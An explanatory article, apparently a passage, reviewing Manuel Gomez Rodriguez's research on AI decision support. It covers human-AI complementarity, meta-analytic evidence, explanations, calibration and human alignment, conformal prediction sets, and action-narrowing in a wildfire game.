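# Manuel Gomez Rodriguez on AI that supports human decisions instead of replacing them

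## The case for supporting human decisions rather than automating them

Manuel Gomez Rodriguez is a computer scientist who studies how machine learning can help people make better decisions. Gomez Rodriguez earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford, joined the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany in 2014, and has been tenured there since 2021. Gomez Rodriguez leads the institute's Human-Centric Machine Learning group and has received two European Research Council grants, a Starting Grant in 2020 for a project called HumanML and a Consolidator Grant in 2024 for research on counterfactual reasoning.

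A decision support system is software that helps a person make a decision. Under full automation, an AI model makes every decision without human involvement. For example, a dermatologist might have to choose among five possible diagnoses for a skin lesion. In a fully automated clinic, the model would diagnose the lesion from a photograph, and its diagnosis would go straight into the patient's file. With a decision support system, the dermatologist would look at the model's output, such as a suggested diagnosis, a probability or a shortlist, and then decide.

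Gomez Rodriguez and his co-authors use "human agency" to mean how much freedom a system leaves a person to choose among the options. The dermatologist keeps full agency if the software suggests a diagnosis but still allows all five, and loses some if it accepts only an answer from a shortlist of two. This definition leaves out much of what the everyday word covers, such as responsibility for one's work.

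Human-AI complementarity means that a person using an AI system decides better than either the person or the AI alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dermatologist alone is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the model alone in 85. If the dermatologist is right in 83 cases when using the model, the system has helped, but the clinic would do better to let the model decide alone. They would need to be right in at least 86 cases together to achieve complementarity. Straitouri (2026), a doctoral student at the institute, calls complementarity the "ultimate goal" of AI-assisted decision support in the talk *Designing Systems to Improve Humans, Reliably*.

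Gomez Rodriguez has set out the position in grant texts, an interview, talks and papers, for different audiences. The grant texts describe what a project will do and are written to persuade a funder. The later interview, on CORDIS, the European Commission's portal for results of EU-funded research, tends to emphasize good news. In June 2023 Gomez Rodriguez announced a presentation called "Improving Decision Support with Machine Learning, Provably", where "provably" means that a theorem backs the claim under stated assumptions. In *Improving decision making with machine learning provably*, a lecture on the same theme, Gomez Rodriguez described an experiment in which experts did better when the system limited their agency, a surprising example from an advocate of human decisions. The proofs and experiments are in the papers, most of which are joint work, often with a student as first author,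 so all the coauthors share credit for the results.

### The feedback loop

In the HumanML grant text, which appears in CORDIS's *A more human approach to machine learning*, Gomez Rodriguez objects to model builders' habit of designing models to decide on their own and training them on passively collected data. Such data, like a bank's records of past loans, accumulate in the ordinary course of business, without anyone varying decisions on purpose to see what would happen.

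According to the grant text, human and algorithmic decisions "feed on and influence each other" where these models are used. In credit scoring, for example, which is one of the project's listed applications, if loan officers turn away most applicants from one district, the bank has few records of loans repaid there. A model trained on those records has little basis for giving the next applicant from the district a high score. Officers see the low score and refuse again, and the refusal is added to the next round of training data. The pattern can last even if nobody is prejudiced after the first round. Gomez Rodriguez argues that this feedback loop currently perpetuates or even amplifies biases and inequalities, and that a designer who treats the model as the only decision maker will not see it.

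Gomez Rodriguez proposes that designers account for how people will react to a model's decisions when they build it, including applicants who change their behaviour strategically to get a better result. Designers should also give those people information they can act on. The models should work at different levels of automation, so that someone has to choose how much the machine decides.

The grant text for Gomez Rodriguez's project lists missteps for which critics have blamed machine learning: discrimination against minorities, car accidents, polarisation and misleading people on social media. CORDIS's *Human-Centric Machine Learning*, the project's progress report for the period up to April 2025, traces them all to a tradition of designing models, in a way, "to replace humans". That is a lot for one cause to explain. The loan example fits well, but a car that fails to register a pedestrian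 has a perception problem, and it isn't obvious that a different design aim would have fixed it.

Gomez Rodriguez opposes replacement as designers' default aim, but his position leaves plenty of room for automation. According to the progress report on CORDIS, HumanML produced models that make a given fraction of the decisions and leave the rest to people. One version suits separate cases shared among several experts, as in medical diagnosis, and another suits a chain of linked decisions with one person in charge, as in semi-autonomous driving. A later joint paper, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2025), applies a similar split to matching tasks. It describes a system that makes some of the decisions and defers the others, and that outperformed both the people and the algorithm working alone in a study with 800 participants.

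If people react to a model, its designers need an account of how they react, but it does not follow that a person should make the final call. A bank could automate every loan decision and still correct for strategic applicants and thin records, and some of HumanML's own methods for strategic behaviour would help it do so. To justify leaving people in charge, Gomez Rodriguez needs the further claim that a person and a model together decide better than either would alone.

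### Whether two heads beat the better one

Gomez Rodriguez makes that claim most boldly in the CORDIS interview *AI just needs a little of that human touch*. He invokes the saying that "two heads are better than one", with the project's models as the additional head, and says the resulting decision is better than a human or an algorithm could achieve alone. His claim is about particular systems, some of which the group has tested in its own experiments. The saying has often not held for people working with AI more generally.

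The best-known test is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, which yielded 370 comparisons. The paper put accuracy, error and quality on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores; by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, the combination performed well above people alone (+0.64) but below whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

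Two breakdowns of that average are relevant to Gomez Rodriguez's work, one by type of task and one by whether the human or the AI was stronger alone. When participants chose from a finite set of options, as in most tasks decision support is designed for, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (+0.19) but not statistically distinguishable from zero. The combination outperformed both the human and the AI by 0.46 when the human was stronger alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

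Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same and changed only the task. On classifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't. If that is right, this sort of teamwork will become less likely to help as models improve, because the AI will outperform people on more tasks, as it did on the hotel reviews.

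The experiments in that analysis mostly predate chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost no overlap in studies. In the October 2026 results, human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53, across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, but trailed the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the effect sizes, since few experimenters measured the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and people checked 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying coding is probably wrong. Still, both effects are in the same direction as in the earlier analysis.

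The saying fails as a generalisation, but the evidence is more favourable to Gomez Rodriguez if it is read as a design goal, because the experiments tested mostly one kind of system. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received input from an algorithm and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (+0.22), but with only four effect sizes, it could easily be due to chance. In the newer data, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results against both baselines where people and AI divided the labour, though they regard the finding as exploratory. These results are at least compatible with HumanML's interest in splitting decisions between model and person.

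Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that combining independent human and AI judgements with a statistical formula has well-documented gains over both. The gains tend to vanish when a person has to do the combining, which suggests that the potential is there but people struggle to realise it. The team, led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, suspected that the experiments had given people no chance to learn how. They went back to all 74 papers and coded each for whether it included outcome feedback (telling participants the right answer after a decision), practice rounds and similar features.

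The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback. Ten of the 74 offered feedback in at least some conditions. None compared feedback with no feedback within one experiment, so the team could only compare across studies, using a Bayesian regression. As before, the estimates below compare the pair's performance with that of the better of the two alone.

| Conditions compared by Berger and colleagues | Effect sizes | Estimate (g) | 95% credible interval |
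|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The main finding is the contrast between the last two rows. Among studies with explanations, those with feedback did better by 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The direction stayed the same when the team added the other study features from the 2024 analysis one at a time. Berger and colleagues read this as a sign that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the truth, which is relevant to the wider, rather mixed evidence about explanations.

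The central conclusion of Max Planck Neuroscience's press release *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) is that the potential of human-AI collaboration "is underestimated". That seems right about how researchers have designed their experiments, but it is generous given the numbers. The only clearly non-zero estimate in the table is negative, and the encouraging row is based on 24 effect sizes from studies that may differ in other ways. The team calls the results correlational and asks for experiments that vary feedback directly.

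Another difficulty is that people must learn when to rely on the AI. In three studies with trial-by-trial data, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to side with the better-performing AI when the task gave them informative signals. This brings the human-AI pair closer to the AI's performance, but to exceed it, people must also learn where the AI goes wrong, which is harder. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or partial. A dermatologist may get a biopsy result within days, but a judge who denies bail never finds out what the defendant would have done. Stefan Herzog, who led the research with Julian Berger, told Max Planck Neuroscience that a chatbot's answers can be wrong and are no substitute for independent feedback, and that handing mental work to AI could erode the skills involved.

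The reanalysis therefore supports Gomez Rodriguez's claim less than the press release might suggest. It weakens the inference that human-AI pairs will lose because they have usually lost before, but it does not show that they win.

### Whether beating the better one is the right test

All of this takes for granted that complementarity is what a decision support system should achieve. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, doubt that it can serve as the gold standard. They begin with the usual definition. Let L be the average error on a set of cases with known answers. A human-AI team achieves complementarity on those cases if

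L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }

and fails to achieve it otherwise. Much of their criticism follows from reading the formula closely.

The test compares error rates but ignores how high they are. A doctor who is right 30% of the time and a model that is right 35% of the time would pass by being right 36% of the time together, even though they would still be wrong in 64% of cases. The test is also pass-or-fail, so a gain of a tenth of a point counts the same as a gain of ten points, even if the smaller gain doubled the time per case. And it averages over everyone, so a team can do better overall while its errors grow more unequal between groups of patients. That objection applies directly to HumanML, because Gomez Rodriguez's case began with bias and inequality, and the formula has no term for either.

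Ferrario and colleagues add that nobody can compute complementarity when it would be most useful. The calculation requires the right answers, so researchers can measure complementarity on last year's diagnoses, but a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the model on the current patient. It is also unclear how long a good result stays valid once the model is updated or the doctors change their habits. They also find that the concept has little theory behind it, since researchers can measure complementarity without being able to explain much about how two judgements combine into a better one.

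They propose treating past complementarity as only one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, to weigh together with validation on new data, error rates for different groups, training, and monitoring after deployment. They also want researchers to report how much time and effort the gain took. This is a sensible correction, but it gives up the old test's main attraction, that anyone could apply it and get an answer. A hospital that has to weigh a dozen indicators can more easily justify a decision it already prefers.

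The proposal also changes what follows from the negative averages. Ferrario and colleagues use the extreme case of a perfect AI. Its error is zero, so no team can do better and complementarity is impossible, yet a doctor who simply defers to it may be part of a perfectly reliable process. Real models only approach this limit, but if a model errs in 2% of cases, even the best conceivable team improves on it by only two percentage points. As models get better, a team has less room to outperform both the person and the model, as Gomez Rodriguez promises, however the system is designed. The reasons for keeping a doctor would then have to be something other than outperforming the model. Vaccaro and colleagues mention settings where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, and there they accept the easier test of whether the system improves on the person alone.

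## Why explanations and confidence scores are not enough

A person and a model can together outperform the better of the two only if the person knows which of the model's answers to accept. In the 2023 lecture, Gomez Rodriguez explained that this is because a model's accuracy varies from case to case. In an invented example, a model is right on 95% of clear chest X-rays and 50% of blurred ones, a doctor is right on 75% of both, and there are two clear images for every blurred one. If the doctor follows the model only on the clear images, the doctor is right on 88% of all images. Always following the model lowers that to 80%, the model's own accuracy. Following it only on the blurred images lowers it to 67%, which is worse than the doctor working alone.

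Designers usually try to help by supplementing a prediction with an explanation, a confidence score (the probability the model assigns to its own prediction) or the model's overall accuracy. The accuracy figure is the same for every X-ray, so it can't help the doctor decide which predictions to trust. Explanations and confidence scores vary with the case. But according to the lecture, such information does "not always" help people know when to trust a prediction. The findings were mixed and seemed to depend on the field, and it remained unclear how to keep experts from trusting a system wrongly. In the abstract of a talk in Cambridge that January, Gomez Rodriguez warned that experts with misplaced trust may perform worse.

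Gomez Rodriguez made the same point about large language models, which were then attracting great interest as decision aids. He argued that people would still need to know when to trust the models' answers, and that building trustworthy decision support from them was "highly non trivial". *The explanation makes sense* (2026) later showed the problem in an experiment where participants classified news articles, first alone and then with a language model's prediction and explanation. When the prediction entirely contradicted the reference label, participants' agreement with that label fell from 26% to 18%. Their confidence rose whether the model was right or wrong.

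### What explanations add

An explanation improves the doctor's sorting only if it makes wrong predictions look less convincing. Recent experiments show little sign that explanations do this. In one of the more careful studies in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with the model's prediction. Adding a map of the image regions behind the prediction raised it to 88.5%, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance.

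Fluent explanations from language models can lead people to rely more on wrong advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, but much of the increase came on trials where the AI was wrong, and accuracy barely changed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overriding wrong advice) by only 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from people accepting correct advice more readily, since they overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%).

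The best evidence that explanations can help comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with or without help from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, added only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

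The format clearly matters, but the reasoning may not have helped radiologists catch errors. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time with the bare diagnosis. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), though a regression that adjusted for this difference still favoured the reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant, but that filter also removes cases where the support made the most difference.

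Dermatologists gained less in a study by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. In it, 76 dermatologists judged images of moles and melanomas, first with the AI's diagnosis and then with explanations in dermatological terms. Their balanced accuracy, which weights melanomas and harmless moles equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. Everyone saw the explanations second, on the same images, so part of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

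A more promising approach is to train explanations for their effect on decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people whether an AI or a human had written a text. Language models gave them hints about what to look for, but no verdict. With ordinary hints, people were right 51.3% of the time, close to chance, even though they learned the right answer after every decision. The team then trained a model to predict people's choices from the text and the hint, and used it to reward hints that led to correct choices. In a new experiment with 693 participants, people given these hints were right an estimated 63.7% of the time, against 55.1% for the best alternative training method. Every group received hints, so the experiment didn't measure how people would have done without them. The results suggest that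 explanations have often failed because nobody optimised them for the decision.

### When a calibrated score misleads

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies. For example, 40% of patients with a calibrated score of 0.4 turn out to be ill. But better calibration does not necessarily lead to better decisions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) reviews work by Vodrahalli and colleagues, who found that people tended to make better decisions with scores skewed away from the true frequencies.

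Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) offered an explanation in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Calibration holds on average over everyone who gets a given score, but a doctor also has a view of the patient, often based on information the model lacks. The average can hide that the same score means different things depending on the doctor's view. The following numbers are invented but satisfy the paper's definitions.

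| Share of patients who are ill | AI score 0.4 | AI score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is worried | 80% | 60% |
| Doctor is not worried | 20% | 60% |
| All patients | 40% | 60% |

At a score of 0.4, the doctor is worried about one patient in three, so the overall rate of illness is one third of 80% plus two thirds of 20%, or 40%. Both scores are therefore perfectly calibrated. The doctor's worry is informative too, since the patients who worry the doctor are never less likely to be ill than the others. Yet among the patients who worry the doctor, a higher AI score means a lower risk.

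Suppose treatment is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 70%. The right policy is to treat only the worrying patients who score 0.4. A doctor who trusts higher scores more won't find this policy, because if they treat worrying patients at 0.4, they will also treat those at 0.6, where the risk is only 60%. Suppose also that treating an ill patient gains 3 points and treating a healthy one loses 7, which puts the break-even point at 70%. With 100 worrying patients at each score, the right policy gains 100 points. Treating both groups gains 100 points and loses 100, and treating neither gains nothing, so this doctor gets no benefit either way.

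Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that infinitely many such situations exist. In each, the score is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence tracks the risk, but every policy under which higher confidence leads to more willingness to act performs worse than the best policy. They call policies that follow this rule rational, which is slightly odd because a doctor who had the table would sensibly break the rule. The difficulty is that doctors don't have the table. The proof also doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice.

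### Aligning the score with the person

The proposed remedy is a condition called human alignment. Let h be the person's confidence that the patient is ill and b the AI's. The scores are perfectly aligned if, whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

P(ill | h, b) ≤ P(ill | h′, b′)

In other words, if both the doctor and the AI are at least as confident about one group of patients as about another, the first group's risk must be at least as high. The table violates this condition by 0.2, because the risk drops from 80% to 60%. Under perfect alignment, some policy that trusts higher scores more is optimal. For approximate alignment, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove an upper bound on the loss that is proportional to the violation. This bound can be very loose. If the 200 worrying patients belong to a clinic of 600, the bound is 2.7 points per patient, while the actual loss is about 0.17.

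Multicalibration, a method from research on algorithmic fairness, produces aligned scores. It requires calibration within each of several groups as well as overall, and here the groups are the person's own levels of confidence. For worrying patients, the system would replace 0.4 with 0.8 and keep 0.6. For the rest, it would replace 0.4 with 0.2. A doctor who treats only patients who score above 0.7 now makes the right choice every time. With real data, calibration is only approximate. But if every group's scores are within α/2 of calibration, the alignment error is at most α, because two errors of α/2 can add up.

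The system therefore has to learn the doctor's confidence before it displays a score, which most current systems don't do. Once the score fully accounts for that confidence, the best policy is to compare the score with a threshold, and software could do that. This is awkward for anyone who wants the doctor to remain the decision maker. The doctor's judgement would still matter as an input, but the doctor could add more at the final step only by knowing something that the stated confidence leaves out.

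Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first checked the theory on existing data from 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, including dating paintings and guessing incomes from census records. People ranked cases better with AI advice than without it on all four tasks, but they beat the AI alone only in recognising cities, where alignment was best. The tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and the researchers ask readers to treat the conclusion with caution until an experiment varies alignment within one task.

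### The card game experiment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ran that experiment with 703 participants in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (2025). In each of 24 rounds, the game drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and stated their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise both answers. They earned a point, worth £0.12, for every correct final guess and lost a point for every wrong one.

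Three groups of about 100 participants used the same perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards each group saw. The first group saw a selection that pulled their impression towards the AI's score, the second saw a selection that pushed their impression away from it, and the third saw an unbiased selection. The largest alignment error was 0.20 in the first group, 0.10 in the second and 0.06 in the third. A fourth group saw cards biased like the first group's, but with scores that the researchers had realigned by multicalibration, using data from another 302 participants. Realignment reduced the largest error from 0.20 to 0.12.

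The researchers counted how often the final guess matched the pile's majority colour, which is the best guess available. Among participants whose first guess was wrong, the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the first group. Among participants whose first guess was right, those two groups ended up with it one or two points less often.

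The effect of alignment itself is probably smaller than 15 points, because the design also changed how often the AI could correct a mistake. In the first group, a pile might be 55% red with an AI score of 46%. The biased selection shows mostly black cards, so the participant guesses black. The AI's score also points to black, so nothing prompts a correction. In the second group, a typical wrong guess might come from a pile that is 45% red with a score of 38%. The participant sees too many red cards and guesses red, but the score correctly points to black. The theory's mechanism also seems too weak to explain the gap, since the best result available to someone who trusts higher scores more differed only minimally between groups.

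The fourth group is a cleaner test, because only the scores changed. Realignment improved the final guesses by two points, both for participants who had started out wrong (weak evidence) and for those who had started out right (decisive evidence). Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from finer adjustment or more calibration data, but the benefit demonstrated so far is two points in a card game that needs no expertise.

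Better scores may help more over time. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) studied how quickly someone could learn the best policy from experience. With four levels of human confidence and 13 AI scores, a learner who can't assume alignment has to work out 52 combinations, but under perfect alignment needs only four cut-offs, one for each level of human confidence. Without alignment, the total loss while learning over T decisions grows at least like √(4 × 13 × T) in the worst case. With perfect alignment, it grows no faster than about √(4 × T × log T). On data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, learning algorithms that used alignment did better than one that didn't, except on the census task. However, the learners were algorithms, and they found out the right answer after every decision, which people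 outside the laboratory often can't do.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) independently supports the idea that confidence scores can help if they carry the right information. It argues that people decide better when an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In its experiment, people judged which colour of dots was most numerous, and one AI assistant was right only 55% of the time but almost always more confident when right than when wrong. Someone who is also right 55% of the time could in principle reach about 80% by following this assistant only when it is confident.

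Human alignment improves confidence scores, but the person still has to weigh a number against a hunch and decide how far to trust it. In his lecture, Gomez Rodriguez described this skill as very hard to teach. He proposed making it unnecessary by having the system offer a short list of answers instead of a single prediction.

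## Narrowing the options a person can choose from

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), including Gomez Rodriguez, developed this idea in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*. For each case, the system removes the answers that an AI model scores as unlikely, and the person must choose from the remaining answers, called the prediction set. For the dermatologist, the set might contain melanoma and harmless mole.

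The dermatologist must choose from the set, because if they could also pick a diagnosis outside it, the problem of knowing when to trust the model would return. The designer now decides how far to trust the model, and can use data to set how readily the system removes answers. Straitouri and colleagues compare this restriction to aircraft systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions in normal operation. They accept that an expert may need to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

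### From scores to a prediction set

A designer could simply keep the model's top three answers every time, but that would be too many for a clear photograph and perhaps too few for a blurred one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that varies the length of the set and controls its coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer. It has four steps:

1. The model gives every possible answer a score between 0 and 1.
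2. The designer takes some calibration cases, which have known answers and played no part in training, and calculates 1 minus the score of the right answer for each. The result is close to 1 if the model was badly wrong.
3. The designer sorts these numbers and picks one as the threshold. For 95% coverage with 99 calibration cases, it is the 95th smallest.
4. For a new case, the set contains every answer for which 1 minus the score is no higher than the threshold.

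Suppose the threshold is 0.88, so every diagnosis with a score of at least 0.12 stays. If the five scores for a lesion are 0.55, 0.25, 0.14, 0.04 and 0.02, the dermatologist chooses among three diagnoses. If they are 0.93, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, only one diagnosis remains.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the right answer if that number is in the first 95 places, which has a probability of 95%. In general, with m calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, average coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(m + 1). This holds even for a poor model, because low scores for right answers raise the threshold and make the sets larger.

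The 95% is an average over cases, so coverage could be 98% for common conditions and far lower for a rare one. It is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, a particular clinic's coverage will typically differ from 95% by about two percentage points, and a larger sample reduces the difference.

### Easy choices against missed answers

A set with all five diagnoses has perfect coverage but doesn't help a person choose, so high coverage isn't enough. A person using the system must choose from the set, so they are certain to be wrong whenever it omits the right answer. Their share of correct decisions is therefore the coverage multiplied by how often they choose correctly when the set contains the right answer. In an invented example where a person alone gets 750 of 1,000 cases right, the system helps only if that share is above 75%.

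| Setting | Cases with the right answer in the set | Correct choices in those cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 1,000 | 75% | 750 |
| 99% coverage | 990 | 80% | 792 |
| 95% coverage | 950 | 90% | 855 |
| 85% coverage | 850 | 96% | 816 |

At 99% coverage the sets are long, and choosing is almost as hard as before. At 85% choosing is easy, but the sets leave out the right answer in 150 cases, so the person can't choose it. The middle setting is the best of the three, although it forces 50 errors, some in cases the person would have got right alone. Getting 855 cases right amounts to complementarity if the model alone gets 850 right, but not if it gets 870.

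### Finding the best setting

The designer can measure coverage from the calibration cases but can't know in advance how well people will choose from each set. In the 2022 paper, Straitouri and colleagues predicted this from the mistakes people make when they choose freely. If dermatologists who see a melanoma call it a melanoma 60% of the time and a mole 30% of the time, the formula predicts that they will choose correctly between those two in 60 out of 90 cases. In simulations based on real human predictions, the system cut the expert's errors by about 80%. But real people may not behave exactly as the formula assumes, as the simulated experts did.

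In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) dropped the formula and used real choices to find the best threshold. They treated the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one without wasting too much money on the others. Each threshold is a machine, and each correct decision is a payout. The algorithm tries different thresholds on successive cases and tracks the average rate of correct decisions for each, with a margin of error. It drops a threshold once the top of its estimated range falls below the bottom of another's.

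With 120 calibration cases there are 120 thresholds to compare, so a standard algorithm needs 120 decisions to try each one once. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduce this number by assuming that removing wrong answers never makes a case harder, which they call counterfactual monotonicity. If a person picks the right answer from a set, they would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contains it. If they miss it, they would also have missed it in any larger set.

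Suppose the right diagnosis is second in the model's ranking, and the dermatologist sees the top three. If they choose correctly, they would also have chosen correctly from the top two. They would have failed with only the top one, which leaves out the right answer. If they choose wrongly from the top three, they would also have failed with four or five. One decision therefore gives results for several thresholds. The algorithm always tests the middle of the thresholds that still lack a result, so it can cover all 120 in about seven decisions.

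The new algorithm also has a smaller upper bound on regret, the average number of correct decisions lost while searching. Over t decisions out of a planned T, regret grows no faster than about √(m × t × log T) for the standard algorithm and √(t × log m × log T) for the new one. With m = 120, the factor that depends on m drops from about 11 to between 2 and 3.

Nobody can test this assumption directly, because a person who has judged a case with one set can't judge it afresh with another. It could fail if an extra wrong option reminds a doctor of a feature to check. An experiment can test a weaker version, that people do better on average with smaller sets that contain the right answer. This held in the researchers' data except for very easy images. They also deliberately created violations by shuffling recorded answers. Even with violations in every image, one of their algorithms found a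 threshold that gave an accuracy only 3.8% below the best available.

### The image study

These data came from a large online experiment in which 2,751 participants made 194,407 predictions about 1,200 distorted photographs. Each photograph showed one of 16 things, such as a bear, a boat or a clock. People choosing freely were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected answers for every set the method could produce for every photograph, so they could test different search algorithms on the same data. The algorithms that used monotonicity lost fewer correct decisions than the standard ones, and their thresholds worked better than the one from the 2022 formula.

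The study also compared two versions of the system. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the set. In the lenient version, they could select "Other" and then name any of the remaining categories. Participants were more accurate with the strict version at every threshold that performed competitively, even though the lenient version let them give the right answer when the set left it out.

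The proposed explanation is that people used their freedom badly. In the lenient version, participants rarely found the right answer when it was outside the set, and more often gave a wrong answer when it was inside. But some of those wrong answers came from within the set, and the strict version doesn't prevent those. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the harm of letting people answer from outside the set. The direct difference in accuracy is better evidence for the strict version, though it comes from paid online participants looking at everyday objects. A specialist might have better reasons for leaving the set.

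In a study closer to practice, Jain and colleagues examined a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions. Physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases, according to *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024). The result is encouraging for shortlists, but it doesn't establish complementarity.

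### Better sets than conformal ones

Conformal prediction ranks answers by the model's scores and keeps those above a cutoff, so it can never drop the top answer and keep the second. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024), which Gomez Rodriguez co-authored, shows that this can be a mistake. In its example, three answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the second or third is right, the expert wrongly picks the first 40% of the time but never confuses the second with the third. When the first is right, the expert guesses at random.

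Conformal prediction can do no better here than offer all three options, and the expert is then right 49% of the time. If the system removes the first answer, the expert always distinguishes the other two and is right 60% of the time. The best set leaves out the most likely answer because including it leads the expert to make mistakes.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and De Toni and colleagues prove that even getting reasonably close is hard in general. They propose a greedy algorithm that builds a set by repeatedly adding the answer that most improves the expert's predicted accuracy. In simulations on photographs with the same level of distortion as in the image study, the simulated expert was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 91.9% with the best conformal sets. With the heaviest distortion, the figures were 87.4% and 86.0%.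 These gains are small, and the algorithm had an advantage because it was given the simulated expert's exact pattern of mistakes.

De Toni and colleagues also found that coverage can be a poor guide to how accurate people will be. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), who are outside the group, similarly argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the link between a coverage guarantee and what decision makers want is unclear. This is less of a problem here because the designer chooses the threshold based on people's results. Straitouri and colleagues point out that their performance guarantee doesn't rely on coverage and would hold for other ways of building sets. But they optimise average accuracy, which counts a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm.

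Other researchers have extended the approach. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) have several experts choose from the same set, and an algorithm selects which experts' answers to use. In simulations with recorded human predictions, the algorithm did better than picking experts at random. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) has the person and the AI build the set together, and defines complementarity by the quality of the set instead of the accuracy of a final answer.

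### The wildfire game

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to tasks that require a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. At each step, the system selects a limited set of actions, called the action set, and the person must choose one of them.

They tested it with a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. On every turn the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire spreads at random, more easily to tiles with more trees. A burning tile left alone burns out after three turns. The aim is to save as many tiles as possible. An AI agent, which had been trained on 150,000 games, scored each burning tile by how much putting it out would help. The system scaled these scores from 0 to 1 and let the player choose the top tile or any tile whose score was within ε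 of the top score. At ε = 0 the player could select only the AI's top choice, and at ε = 1 any burning tile.

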